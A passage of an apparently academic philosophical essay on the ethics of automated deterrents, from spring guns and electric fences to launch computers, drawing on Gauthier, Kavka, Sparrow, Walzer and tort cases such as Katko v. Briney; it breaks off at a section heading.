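The paradox would also disappear if carrying out the threat were right. In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier defended a version of this view, arguing that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is rational to act on it, even though the same act would be irrational in any other context. In that case a human could rationally do whatever the machine would do, and automation would make little difference. Lewis answered that forming the intention and retaliating are different acts, and that each has to be judged on its merits.

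In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up his earlier defence of deterrence but still held that past intentions can give a person reasons to act. He illustrated this view with a puzzle of Kavka's. Someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thought it would be irrational to drink once you had been paid, which makes the intention hard to form. Gauthier thought you should drink, because intending to drink and then drinking leaves you better off than if you had never formed the intention.

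Gauthier supported this by imagining a machine. You could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and a time lock would release the toxin at eight in the morning. If that would convince the scholar, a million dollars would surely be worth the discomfort. Gauthier argued that it must then also be rational to decide to drink the toxin and have a comfortable night.

A failed threat brings no benefit to the person who made it. Gauthier imagined two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One threatens to let it fall into ruin if the other stops helping, and the other stops anyway. If the first farmer carries out her threat, she ends up worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier concluded that carrying out an isolated threat like this is irrational, and that a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make one.

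He allowed an exception for threats that belong to a general policy. A firm that retaliates against every rival that cuts prices may gain enough from the policy as a whole to make a costly act of retaliation worthwhile. But the exception does not cover what he called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on whoever carried it out, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

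This helps explain the appeal of automated retaliation. If Gauthier is right, a rational government can't sincerely threaten a retaliation that would also destroy its own country, but it could build the equivalent of the couch and the time lock. The machine would let it make exactly those threats that no rational person would carry out. Someone who thinks such threats keep the peace will count this as an advantage, but it is also a reason for alarm, because the machine removes a well-founded reluctance to carry them out.

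Gauthier's argument is about rationality, not morality. In *Preempting Oneself*, Leo Katz (1999) asked how morality and the law should judge someone who, for good reasons, has caused himself to do wrong later. In his main example, a Dr. Yu hopes to turn a herb that makes people violent into a life-saving drug, so he takes it himself. He hires reliable bodyguards and goes to a party, where, under the herb's influence, he throws a sharp object at a screaming child, intending to kill. The bodyguards just manage to deflect it. Katz asked whether Yu is guilty of attempted murder and admitted that he couldn't answer.

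A defender of Yu might compare him to a driver who kills a pedestrian during an epileptic seizure. The law asks whether the driver was reckless to get into the car, and does not blame him for what his body did during the seizure. Taking the herb was not reckless, given the bodyguards, so perhaps Yu is innocent. Katz replied that Yu acted voluntarily when he threw the object, whereas the driver was not acting at all. If Yu's earlier precautions excuse him, it becomes hard to convict an ordinary violent man who tried therapy before killing someone.

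Katz thought the same uncertainty affects officials who carry out a savage punishment that their society had good reason to threaten. It doesn't arise for a machine because a machine, like the driver's body during the seizure, does nothing voluntarily. We can judge only the conduct of its builders. They can't excuse themselves by saying that the computer killed the civilians, just as the driver can't blame the seizure if he knew it was coming.

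Katz also constructed an argument on Alexander's behalf that a human may do whatever a device may do. If an owner may keep a crocodile, he may presumably keep a ferocious dog instead, or hire a man with instructions to behave like the dog. If he may hire the man, it seems he may also take an occasional turn himself. Katz thought Kavka would accept all of these arrangements and object only when the guard or the owner had to kill someone.

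Farrell's island example suggests that the argument fails because a crocodile, unlike a human guard, can't see that an intruder has given up. Alexander tried to address this difference by comparing a judge to a castle owner who comes home, finds a forewarned trespasser among his crocodiles, and could call them off with a whistle. Katz was not persuaded, because officials who punish people do more than fail to rescue them. Still, as long as the owner has the whistle, he faces a second decision and has to justify not using it. If he throws it away beforehand, he has to justify that instead, and perhaps the only good reason would be that trespassers were counting on him to use it.

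### Dignity

A builder who has justified to himself the installation of a device may still have wronged the people it harms. Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that everyone is entitled to have a human decide whether to kill them. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, pressed this argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, and Human Rights Watch made a similar one in its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights*.

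1. Killing a person is compatible with her dignity only if whoever decides to kill her recognises that she is a person whose life has value.
2. A machine can't recognise this. It can only match sensor readings to a rule.
3. When an automated deterrent kills someone, no human has made a decision about her.
4. So the killing violates her dignity, even if a human could have permissibly killed her in the same circumstances.

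The first premise implies that much killing by humans is also wrong. The crew of a missile submarine knows nothing about the individuals in the target city, and an artilleryman firing at a map reference rarely knows who is there. If a general awareness that people will die is enough to respect their dignity, the builder of an automated deterrent can have it too. If respect instead requires attention to each person, a human who orders a nuclear launch fails to show it as completely as a computer does.

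Defenders of the argument might reply that an officer at least confronts the killing when it happens, while a state that automates it arranges for nobody to. That does seem callous, but the objection is to the builders' attitude, and they could answer it by thinking hard about the possible victims before switching the system on.

Who the victim is also matters. Leaving a forewarned burglar to choose whether to touch the fence shows him some respect. A child in a targeted city could complain that a computer selected her, but her much more serious complaint is that someone built a system to kill her for what her government did. If she had to choose between a computer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing her and an officer with a one-in-a-hundred chance, she would probably choose the computer. Her preference doesn't settle what dignity requires, since people will accept degrading treatment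 to stay alive, but it would be odd to insist on the officer for her sake.

### Responsibility

Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* made the best-known argument about responsibility. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signaled that they want to surrender, and asked who could be held responsible for the war crime. The argument has these steps.

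1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death in it.
2. The designers are not responsible if they disclosed that the system might choose the wrong targets.
3. The commander is not responsible for choices that she could neither control nor predict.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the machine.

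The second and third steps depend on the system being unpredictable. In his 2023 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Responsibility Gaps*, Nathan Wood objected to treating all autonomous weapons alike in this respect, because they differ so much. Most of the deterrents discussed so far are simple. If a government sets a computer to launch when five bombs explode on its territory, and it launches after five explosions, the computer has done what the government set it to do. The people who ordered it, built it and switched it on are responsible for the result, much as someone who plants a bomb is responsible for the explosion.

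A learning system that picks its own targets is a harder case. But a commander who uses a weapon she can't predict is still responsible for taking that risk, just as the epileptic driver is responsible for choosing to drive. Sparrow could fairly answer that this makes her guilty only of recklessness, while the victims have suffered something more like murder, so nobody bears the rest of the blame. But that can happen with any dangerous technology. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that regulators could set a tolerable failure rate for such weapons, as they do for other engineered products. Somebody would then be to blame if the weapon fell short of the standard, but a failure within the standard might be nobody's fault. A bereaved family may find that hard to accept, as they would if a properly built bridge had collapsed.

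A device that nobody can switch off creates a different problem, because it may outlast its builders' time in office. Suppose a government installs one for thirty years and loses the next election. Its successors did not choose the device and can't remove it. By the time it kills anyone, the people who decided to install it may be dead, leaving nobody to hold accountable for that decision. One remedy is a short fixed term, so that each government has to renew the device or let it lapse. An off switch would also work, because current leaders would then be responsible for deciding to leave the device on.

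### Mercy and changed facts

George Orwell recalled that, as a volunteer in the Spanish Civil War, he once had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. The rules of war would have permitted him to kill the man, and a sensor-triggered gun would have fired. Alex Leveringhaus bases an argument on this sort of restraint in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He argues that a human with a weapon can always choose not to use it, even when killing is permissible, and that this freedom is morally valuable because it leaves room for mercy and pity. On his view, a commander who sends a machine instead removes that freedom, which is a loss even when the machine makes no mistakes.

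Humans are not reliably merciful. A soldier who might spare a man for holding up his trousers might kill another in revenge for a dead friend. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might observe the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they need not feel fear or anger or put their own survival first. Whether human discretion saves lives on balance is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a soldier in a trench and an officer in a missile bunker.

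Mercy can also undermine a deterrent, because an enemy who expects the officer to relent once retaliation has become pointless has less reason to hold back. The builder of an automated retaliation device excludes mercy on purpose. Since mercy is by definition more than a wrongdoer can demand, it is hard to say that he is owed even the chance of it. Third parties are in a different position. Someone who decides not to bomb a city of innocent people is not showing them mercy, because they have done nothing wrong.

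The lack of a human decision does matter when facts change and someone must judge them, as with the reformed attacker on the island or Stanislav Petrov's decision to disbelieve the warning on his screen. A rule written in advance can't cover everything that might happen before the device responds. The builder can add sensors and exceptions for the situations he foresees, but Petrov was useful because he could doubt the sensors themselves.

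Letting an officer judge whether an attack is real need not weaken deterrence much. An enemy planning a real attack gains little from knowing that she will check, if she has time to do it and will retaliate once she is sure. He would gain more if she might refuse even then. In principle, a builder could have a human confirm the attack and automate the response after that. In practice, confirmation is difficult to separate from the decision to retaliate, because an officer who can't bear to retaliate can always withhold confirmation by claiming to doubt the radar.

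### Two systems with the same record

Suppose two retaliation systems have the same rate of false alarms, the same deterrent effect and the same expected number of victims. One is fully automatic. The other has an officer who must press a button, and who always presses it when the alarm sounds. Her presence makes no difference to the people under the missiles. She may feel the weight of what she is doing, but it seems implausible that this would make their deaths permissible if they were otherwise wrong. Leveringhaus would say it matters that she could refuse. But if she never does, even when the alarm is false, her freedom to refuse matters very little to anyone she kills.

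If she sometimes refuses, the two systems have different records, and we can ask whether her refusals do more good than harm. This suggests that a human decision at the moment of harm matters for its effects rather than as a separate moral requirement. It affects how often the system responds by mistake, whether it spares people when harming them has become pointless, how well it deters, and whether a living person has to answer for the result. Someone who accepts the first premise of the dignity argument will disagree, but would have to explain why an officer who presses a button on command satisfies that premise.

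These effects can still be decisive. Leaving the human out is part of the one act that a builder has to justify, so he must show that this does enough good to outweigh the mistakes a human would have caught. That may be easy for an electric fence that stuns burglars. But with a launch computer, a person able and willing to disbelieve the alarm may be all that prevents a faulty sensor from killing millions, so the builder would need an extremely good reason to leave her out.

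## Harm to people who did nothing to trigger the device

A spring gun is a firearm fixed in place and rigged to fire when someone trips a wire or opens a door. Landowners set them against poachers and thieves, but the guns fired whether or not the person was a threat, and sometimes shot people who had come for other reasons. Courts heard the resulting lawsuits long before anyone proposed a launch computer. These cases help separate the complaint that automated deterrents treat wrongdoers too harshly from the complaint that they hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

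### The spring gun cases

The plaintiff in *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820) entered a wood knowing that it contained spring guns. He accidentally stepped on a wire, a gun injured him, and the Court of King's Bench refused him damages. According to *Johnson v. Patterson*, an 1840 Connecticut decision that rejected the English doctrine, Justice Holroyd reasoned that a man who trespasses after express notice fires the gun himself. Alexander's two principles would have supported the owner, because Ilott had been warned and had no right to be in the wood. In 1827, after a public outcry, Parliament made it an offence to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser, except at night in a dwelling house.

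*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) concerned an injury from before the Act. Holbrook grew tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun with wires across the garden paths. Bird, who was nineteen, went in to fetch a stray peafowl. He didn't notice the wires and nobody had told him about the gun, which wounded him severely above the knee, according to Quimbee's summary, *Bird v. Holbrook*.

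Bird won. Chief Justice Best relied mainly on the lack of a warning, which suggested to him that Holbrook had set the gun to injure trespassers rather than to deter them. Justice Burrough instead reasoned that Bird was only a trespasser, and that Holbrook could not lawfully even have detained him if he had been there. Burrough added that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Under this in-person rule, an owner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do if he were present.

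The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse several miles from their home, and intruders had been breaking into it for about ten years. The Brineys boarded up the windows, posted "no trespass" signs and complained to the sheriffs of two counties. Finally they fastened a shotgun to an iron bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at the height of an intruder's stomach, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun, and Edward admitted at trial that he had wanted it to surprise intruders.

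About a month later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, broke in with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower right leg. He spent forty days in hospital, and the injury left him with a permanent deformity. He pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20 and received a $50 fine and a suspended jail term. He then sued the Brineys, and the jury awarded him $20,000 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages.

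The court upheld the award and approved jury instructions that an owner may not set a device likely to kill or seriously injure trespassers, unless the trespasser is committing a violent or capital felony or endangering someone's life. It did not decide whether punitive damages are proper in such a case, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the question at trial. CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a chapter of a law casebook, adds that the Brineys had to sell 80 of their 120 acres to pay, and that public anger led several states to introduce "Briney Bills" strengthening the right of self-defence.

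Neither Bird nor Katko had any warning of the gun, so Alexander could agree with both results. But the Iowa court also quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which an owner can't gain a right to use a deadly device by giving notice of it. The legal scholars Bohlen and Burns had explained why in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (1926). An owner who stands in his wood and threatens to shoot anyone who comes in gains no right to shoot by making the threat, as everyone agrees and the judges in *Ilott* conceded. A trespasser who walks on is taking a chance that the owner will relent, and it is hard to see why he should lose more of his rights by taking a chance that he will miss the wires in a wood full of spring guns. Bohlen and Burns thought that an advance warning could replace the shout an owner must usually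 give before using force, but could not increase the amount of force he may use.

They also doubted that the in-person rule was a general principle of the common law. Courts allow barbed wire, even though it can scratch a harmless trespasser whom the owner would have no right to scratch himself, because the injury is slight and no other fence works as well. So even in private law, a device may sometimes do a little more than its owner could lawfully do in person, if the harm is small and the device is needed.

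### Excessive force and danger to the innocent

Shooting Katko, a thief, was wrong because stealing fruit jars doesn't justify destroying part of a man's leg. Bird wasn't stealing anything, so his injury would have been wrong even if the law had allowed Holbrook to shoot tulip thieves on sight. These two complaints are easy to confuse because the in-person rule covers both.

*People v. Ceballos* (1974) concerned a pistol that Don Ceballos had wired to his garage door after an attempted break-in. It shot an unarmed sixteen-year-old in the face as he forced the door open. The Supreme Court of California held that this was excessive because nobody was in the house for the burglar to threaten. It separately objected to deadly devices in general because they endanger "children, firemen and policemen". Bohlen and Burns describe such a case in Virginia, where a shopkeeper's spring gun killed a policeman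 who was trying the door, and a jury convicted the shopkeeper of murder.

Ceballos argued that he would have been entitled to shoot the boy in person. The court disagreed, and added that in criminal law the argument would fail even if he had been, because it would make guilt depend on luck. If two owners set identical guns, one could go free because a murderer opened his door, and the other could go to prison because a child did.

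A man who is present may be excused if he reasonably mistakes a harmless visitor for a dangerous burglar. In *State v. Green* (1921), a South Carolina court denied this excuse to someone who had left a gun set to fire in his absence. Bohlen and Burns approved, because a person on the spot might still realise what was happening, however suspicious the circumstances. The same reason supports having someone like Petrov monitor a missile-warning screen.

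Meyerowitz (2019), in the law journal column *Landmarks*, considers what *Katko* implies for security robots. If such a robot never made mistakes, such as confusing firemen with burglars, the danger to innocent entrants and the objection about luck would disappear. The objection to excessive force would remain, because the robot would still not be allowed to shoot Katko for taking bottles. If it shot only people who were about to murder someone in the house, neither objection would apply and the in-person rule would permit it. The in-person rule is a little stricter than Farrell's view, which allows a device to kill an attacker who has failed and repented. The intended victim could not lawfully shoot him by then, so under the in-person rule the device could not either.

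With the missile computer, the two complaints switch in importance. A country under nuclear attack has a very strong claim to use deadly force against those responsible, so the leaders who ordered the attack could hardly call the response excessive. The more serious complaint is that the response would also harm everyone else in the city. Better sensors would prevent mistaken activations, but they would not protect people who live near the right target.

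Spring-gun law can't settle what states may do. Getzler (2006) argues in *Use of Force in Protecting Property* that private and criminal law give only limited guidance on the legality of force by states. But the distinction between the two complaints applies no matter who owns the device, and a state must answer both.

### Five kinds of third party

According to the private argument, a person might have no complaint about being harmed because she received a warning, did wrong, or accepted the risk. Each reason applies more to some third parties than to others.

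| Third party | Notice | Wrongdoing | Acceptance of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of a mistaken activation | Useless unless it explains what triggers a mistake | None | Only if she knew of the danger and could easily have avoided it |
| Bystander near a real attacker | Useful only if he can stay away | None | Possible, for example if he chose to work at a missile base |
| Coerced or deceived attacker | No help to the deceived, and the coerced can't safely obey it | Excused | None that was free |
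| Uninvolved citizen of the attacking state | She can't act on it | None, or a slight share | None, unless she could easily have left |
| Person in a neutral state | He can't act on it | None | None |

If Holbrook had posted a sign about his spring gun, Bird might have asked him to fetch the peahen and avoided being shot. A Soviet launch computer would have killed Americans after the false alarm in 1983, and no warning could have protected them. A warning could only have deterred their government from attacking, which it hadn't done.

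A warning shifts responsibility onto someone only if he has no right to do what he is warned against. In *State v. Moore*, a Connecticut case of 1863, a shopkeeper told the public that he had set guns in his shop to stop burglars, and travellers on the road outside were afraid that one would go off by accident. The court doubted that setting the guns was unlawful in itself, but said that he might be liable for any injury, and guilty of creating a nuisance if he endangered the public. The travellers had as much notice as any burglar, but to be safe they would have had to stop using a public road, whereas a burglar only had to give up burglary, which he had no right to commit.

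A coerced attacker knows what he is doing, as when a conscript walks towards an automated gun at the border because his officers will shoot him if he doesn't. Alexander's satellite would spare him because of the duress, but no existing gun could detect it. The soldiers behind the gun may still be entitled to stop him, since many people think you may defend yourself against someone who threatens your life through no fault of his own. That permission comes from the need to stop the attack, so it could support a denial system. It would not support punishing him afterwards, or killing a lorry driver's family because someone hid a bomb in his lorry.

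The argument from shared responsibility is strongest for citizens of the attacking state. A woman who voted for an aggressive government and cheered its threats may bear some blame for the war that follows. But she usually would not have known of the attack in advance, and the missile would also kill her neighbour who voted the other way. Her share of the blame might justify making her pay higher taxes for reparations, but it seems far too small to justify killing her. Alexander's own satellite spares everyone who did not knowingly commit the crime, so by that standard she would survive.

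Neutral countries have the clearest complaint. During the first winter of the Second World War, Winston Churchill urged the British cabinet to mine Norway's waters, so that ships carrying iron ore to Germany would have to sail into the open sea. This was likely to bring the war to Norway. Churchill argued that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small nations, and that they should not restrict how it fought. The political philosopher Michael Walzer later objected that the justice of Britain's cause could not reduce the rights of Norwegians, who had attacked nobody and had chosen not to fight. Similarly, the guilt of the state that started a nuclear exchange does not reduce the rights of a farmer under drifting fallout.

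### Side effects and means

An interceptor may drop burning debris on a village, and a retaliatory missile may destroy one. Many philosophers think the difference between these harms matters morally. According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, harming innocent people as a means to an end is much harder to justify than harming them as a side effect that one foresees and regrets.

A rough test of whether harm to innocent people is a means of deterrence or a side effect is whether the device would still serve its purpose if they were not there. An interceptor would work just as well over an empty field. A threat to destroy cities would not deter anyone if the cities were empty, because the deterrent is the prospect of losing the people in them. Even with such a threat, fallout on a neutral country is a side effect, since the threat would be just as frightening if the wind carried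 the fallout elsewhere.

The law is fairly tolerant of unintended harm. If a man shoots at a murderous attacker and hits a stranger who suddenly steps out of a doorway, he is not liable unless he should have realised that he was creating an undue risk. What counts as undue depends partly on how much danger he is in. He would be liable if he fired the same shot for no reason. Bohlen and Burns suggested that a householder might have the same defence for a spring gun protecting people asleep in an occupied house, though they admitted that no court had adopted this view. Their analogy could help a state defend an interceptor or a well-sited gun. It would not help a state that aims at a city, because the man defending himself was not trying to hit the stranger.

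Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, looked for a middle position. He thought a state could deter its enemy while aiming only at military targets, because both sides would know that the strikes would still kill enormous numbers of civilians nearby. These deaths would be a side effect of legitimate attacks. Walzer replied that anyone who designs a strategy that depends so heavily on these deaths must accept responsibility for them. If a new missile could destroy the same bases without hurting any civilians, Ramsey's strategist would apparently have to consider it a weaker deterrent.

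Walzer's criticism seems right, but it doesn't apply to every threat against military targets. Some governments may value their fleets or their hold on power enough to be deterred by a threat to either. Kenny asked whether any use of nuclear weapons is both morally justified and extensive enough to support a deterrent, and noted that defenders of deterrence did not claim that marginal uses alone would be enough. The answer is partly technical. According to an essay in VQR, an ethical argument may depend on whether the distinction between military and civilian targets could hold in a real war. If a port is in the middle of a city, it may be impossible to attack it without harming civilians, even if planners name only the port as the target.

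### Hostages

Ramsey gave a famous example for the case where a state does rely on killing civilians. In it, nobody dies on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver has discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, since it uses innocent lives merely to restrain the drivers. People in a targeted city seem to be in the same position as the babies, because someone has put them in danger to control somebody else's behaviour.

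Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that ordinary hostages lose their freedom, whereas people living under a nuclear threat go to work, raise children and mostly forget about it. He still considered the threat immoral but, as Hendrickson recounts in *In Defense of Realism*, reluctantly accepted deterrence even though it threatened the lives of millions of civilians. "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it", Walzer wrote, and he thought the threat seemed defensible compared with carrying it out.

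Kavka observed that a retaliatory intention may prevent a serious offence "without actually harming anyone". If the threat works, the inhabitants of the threatened cities have lost nothing, and many people elsewhere are alive who would otherwise have died in the war. It is not obvious what the inhabitants could complain about.

This reply is strongest after the danger has passed, but a government has to decide whether to install the device without knowing that the threat will work. In the earlier example, the builder accepted a 1% chance of killing 50 million people. Even though they will probably survive, he has to consider them, just as a drunk driver has to consider the pedestrians he will probably miss.

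Automation weakens the reply further. A government whose officers control the missiles could threaten a city while privately resolving never to attack it. The inhabitants would be in much less danger than they appeared to be, though an accident or a change of leader could still get them killed. A government that connects a working launch computer can no longer bluff. The computer could also activate by mistake, and the threat would then have harmed people even though it had deterred every attack.

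Ramsey's traffic scheme would lose most of its horror if an invisible shield protected the babies from every collision and they slept through the whole weekend. Some people would still object, and it would be odd to do this to a baby without asking its parents. But the difference the shield makes suggests that the hostage objection is mainly about risk. The objection can therefore survive McMahan's rejection of the argument from wrongful intention, because people can complain about being put in danger whatever the person endangering them intends. If the objection is mainly about risk, the size of the risk also matters, and the objection is less serious if the device makes the hostages themselves safer by preventing a war that would have killed many of them.

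### The kind of reason that could fill the gap

The argument for the fence therefore doesn't extend to third parties. It depends on the burglar knowing about the danger, having no right to enter, and choosing to take the risk. A schoolteacher in the target city also knows about the danger from the missile computer, but knowing doesn't help her, and she has neither trespassed nor chosen to take the risk. This would still be true if the attackers were guiltier or the warning were clearer.

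The builder needs a reason for harming people who have kept all their rights. The legal defence of necessity offers something similar. When fire was spreading through San Francisco in December 1849, the city's chief magistrate, Geary, had a house blown up to stop it while the owners were still trying to carry out their goods. They sued, and in 1853 the Supreme Court of California found for Geary in a decision that CALI reprints. The owners had done nothing wrong and had not agreed to lose their house, but the court reasoned that destroying it was necessary to save the buildings around it.

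This is the right kind of reason, but the case was easy because the fire would have consumed the house anyway and Geary destroyed property rather than people. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), from the same chapter, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and it did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay. A person may be justified in harming someone and still owe him compensation. A state could pay for a damaged dock, and perhaps for a field contaminated by fallout, but it can't compensate the people its deterrent kills.

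Walzer thought that Britain could override Norway's rights if that were truly necessary to defeat Nazism. But he denied that mining Norwegian waters in April 1940 met this condition, because the British were hoping for a quick victory rather than facing imminent defeat. Even then, the Norwegians' rights would have remained in full force, which is why overriding them needed such a strong reason.

The danger that an automated deterrent creates for third parties would be justified only if the device prevented enough harm to outweigh it and no safer policy would do as well. Judging this requires comparing probabilities as well as outcomes. In McMahan's (1986) Cold War example, someone who thinks it better to be "red than dead" might prefer a policy that makes nuclear war less likely, even if it makes Soviet domination more likely. An opponent might fear Soviet rule more, or doubt that the policy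 would reduce the chance of war. The two could disagree about this without considering whether the Soviet leaders had been warned.

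## What changes when the builder is a state

Suppose a gang has sworn to kill a householder's family, the staff of a company's laboratory and the witnesses in a government safe house. The householder, the company and the government each put up the same lethal electric fence, with the same outer wall and warning signs. The fences are equally good at keeping the gang out, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing an innocent person, such as a child who climbs the wall to get her ball back.

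If a fence kills a child, it is hard to see why her parents' complaint should depend on who owns it. They may be angrier with a government because it acted in their name and spent their taxes, but that is an objection to having had to take part. If the government ruled an island of forty people and had one constable and no more money than the householder, it would seem to need no better justification for the fence than he does. So being a state probably doesn't matter in itself. Alexander assumed this when he judged the sheriff's courthouse gun by the same principles as a private moat. But most governments differ from the island's in ways that affect what they may build.

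### Small risks and predictable deaths

A large country might have 10,000 safe houses. If it fences them all, it should expect about one innocent death a year, or ten in a decade. The chance of no innocent deaths in that decade is about 1 in 22,000. A householder can reasonably hope that his own fence will never hurt anyone innocent, but the minister who approves the national programme can be almost certain that one of its fences will.

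This doesn't necessarily make the programme worse. If one fence does enough good to justify its risk, 10,000 fences may do 10,000 times as much good. Ten thousand householders acting separately would also kill about one innocent person a year. In a note to *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander suggested that it may be easier to justify practices that create risks for "statistical persons" than deliberately giving known individuals worse than they deserve. For example, a country that holds thousands of criminal trials will convict some innocent people, but few of us think it should stop.

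But the minister can't call the deaths bad luck, and she can notice things that the householders would miss. A postman who visits fifty fenced houses faces the risk fifty times and gets no protection from any of the fences. The last thousand fences may also do much less good than the first thousand. A company that owned 10,000 fences would have to consider all this too, so the difference comes from making policy on a large scale, which states do more often than anyone else.

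### Other ways of reducing the danger

A defender may harm someone only if she has no less harmful way to protect herself. In *Deterrence and Self-Defence* (2021), Nadine Elzein argues that this condition is harder for policymakers to meet than for individuals. She adapts an example from Robert Nozick, in which an innocent man is falling down a well and will crush the woman at the bottom unless she disintegrates him with a ray gun. Elzein supposes that the woman works in the well every day, that people constantly fall in from a windy mountain path, and that she has never put up a sign, a fence or a net. After years of shooting dozens of people a day, the woman can hardly claim that she had no less harmful way to protect herself.

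Elzein thinks such a person keeps the right to defend herself. If a man lives next to a research facility whose violent but blameless subjects keep walking in through his open front door, he may still fight off the hundredth, but by then his failure to close the door is a serious wrong. Elzein doesn't demand every conceivable precaution, since nobody has to wear a suit of armour in case of a knife attack. On her account, harming someone counts less as a last resort the more easily the defender could have prevented the danger harmlessly, the greater the defender's special responsibility for preventing it, and the more often the defender's neglect makes violence necessary.

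Governments usually do badly on all these criteria. The householder may have only his fence, but the government could arrest the gang, move witnesses to another city, or build a wall too high for a child to climb. Beyleveld and Brownsword's *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling* uses the term "technological management" for measures like the wall, which remove an option instead of penalising people who take it. One of its examples is a supermarket trolley whose wheels lock when someone tries to take it away.

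It also matters that people install deterrents in advance. A builder is still deciding how to prevent an attack, while someone already under attack has to deal with the danger as she finds it. Elzein compares the builder's decision to choosing between a fence around the well and a better ray gun. The householder faces the same decision, and should certainly consider a stronger lock.

Elzein was writing about criminal punishment, and her argument applies less neatly to war. Many of the measures she recommends, such as preschool programmes and reducing exposure to lead, work only in places that a government controls, so it can't use them on a hostile country's generals. Unlike a householder, a state also has no police to call. A small country with an aggressive neighbour may have fewer alternatives than a family in a quiet suburb, so whether a deterrent is necessary has to depend on the particular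 government's options.

A government that can't prevent an attack may still have several ways to respond to one. It might show that it needs missiles without showing that it needs a computer to launch them. For example, if its missiles are protected well enough to survive a first strike, its leaders will have time to check whether a warning of attack is real.

### Paying for the system and living under it

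A taxpayer can't stop paying for a launch computer that she thinks is monstrous, and she may also have to live next to it. The householder pays for his own fence, while the company's shareholders can sell their shares and its employees can leave, though they may lose something by doing so.

Farrell (1995), in *Deterrence and the Just Distribution of Harm*, points out that everyone would know a real device could harm innocent people. The builder would therefore have to justify the risk and fear it creates simply by being switched on, as well as any harm it eventually does. A frightening private fence affects the neighbours, but a government's device can frighten the whole population, whose taxes also pay for it.

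A government has good reason to make everyone pay for defence, because a deterrent that protects a country protects everyone in it, and if payment were voluntary, many people would wait for others to pay. But a government that won't let people opt out owes them a reason to accept the arrangement. Finkelstein (2006) proposes a demanding standard for punishment, which is whether rational people would agree to it given both its deterrent value and what they would lose if they were punished. She argues that they would reject the death penalty even though it deters.

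Under a test like this, the question is whether people would accept the fence if they might turn out to be either the witness or the child. They might accept it at an error rate of 1 in 10,000. They would have more reason to refuse if the government had put all the safe houses in one poor district, and they couldn't judge at all if it kept the error rate secret. A company that owned an entire town would owe its residents a similar justification, since leaving the town would be almost as hard for them as leaving a country.

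### What a duty to protect adds

There are also reasons to allow a state more. An ordinary citizen has no general duty to guard strangers, but protecting people is one of the main reasons to have a government. A citizen also usually has to wait until an attack is imminent before using force. Kimberly Ferzan points out in *Self-Defense and the State* that the state can and should act earlier, by investigating plots, enforcing restraining orders and, in limited cases, detaining dangerous people.

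A state can also settle disputes. If two neighbours disagree about where their boundary runs, neither can make the other a trespasser by electrifying the disputed strip, but a court can decide the matter for both. Its authority depends partly on hearing each side, which a fence can't do. A state's courts don't have this authority over a dispute with another state, because each government is then like one of the neighbours.

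Public authorities can compensate people too. Alexander discusses speed bumps, a mild automated deterrent. They jolt a driver rushing a very ill passenger to hospital as hard as a joyrider. He suggests that the authority might pay for damage when the driver has a good excuse. Such compensation makes speed bumps easier to defend.

None of these powers obviously permits a state to kill innocent people. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule come closer to arguing that a state's duties permit it. They think the distinction between acts and omissions is misleading for a government because a government is "a special kind of moral agent". They argue that the state is obliged to carry out executions if these would prevent more killings than they inflict. By the same reasoning, a government that declined to build a life-saving launch computer would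 be responsible for the deaths the computer would have prevented.

David Enoch took a related view in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007), arguing that the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it has no moral weight of its own when a state acts. If he is right, a government could not excuse the debris from an interceptor by calling it a side effect, and critics of the missile computer could not object that it uses the people in the target city as a means. Both systems would have to be judged on other grounds, such as how many people they were likely to kill.

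Carol Steiker, replying to Sunstein and Vermeule in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005), accepts that governments have special duties. She denies that this makes a murder the state failed to deter morally equivalent to an execution, because an execution is a purposeful killing. *Killing in Good Conscience* adds that the argument for executions would justify other injustices by the state as well. I

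 think of a bodyguard here.

A bodyguard has a duty to protect her client, and she fails in it if she lets an assassin through, but she may not use a passer-by as a shield. Her duty gives her a stronger reason to act than a stranger would have, but it doesn't give her any claim on the passer-by's life. Steiker therefore seems right that a government's special duties don't turn its failures to protect people into killings.

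### Whether self-defence comes before the state

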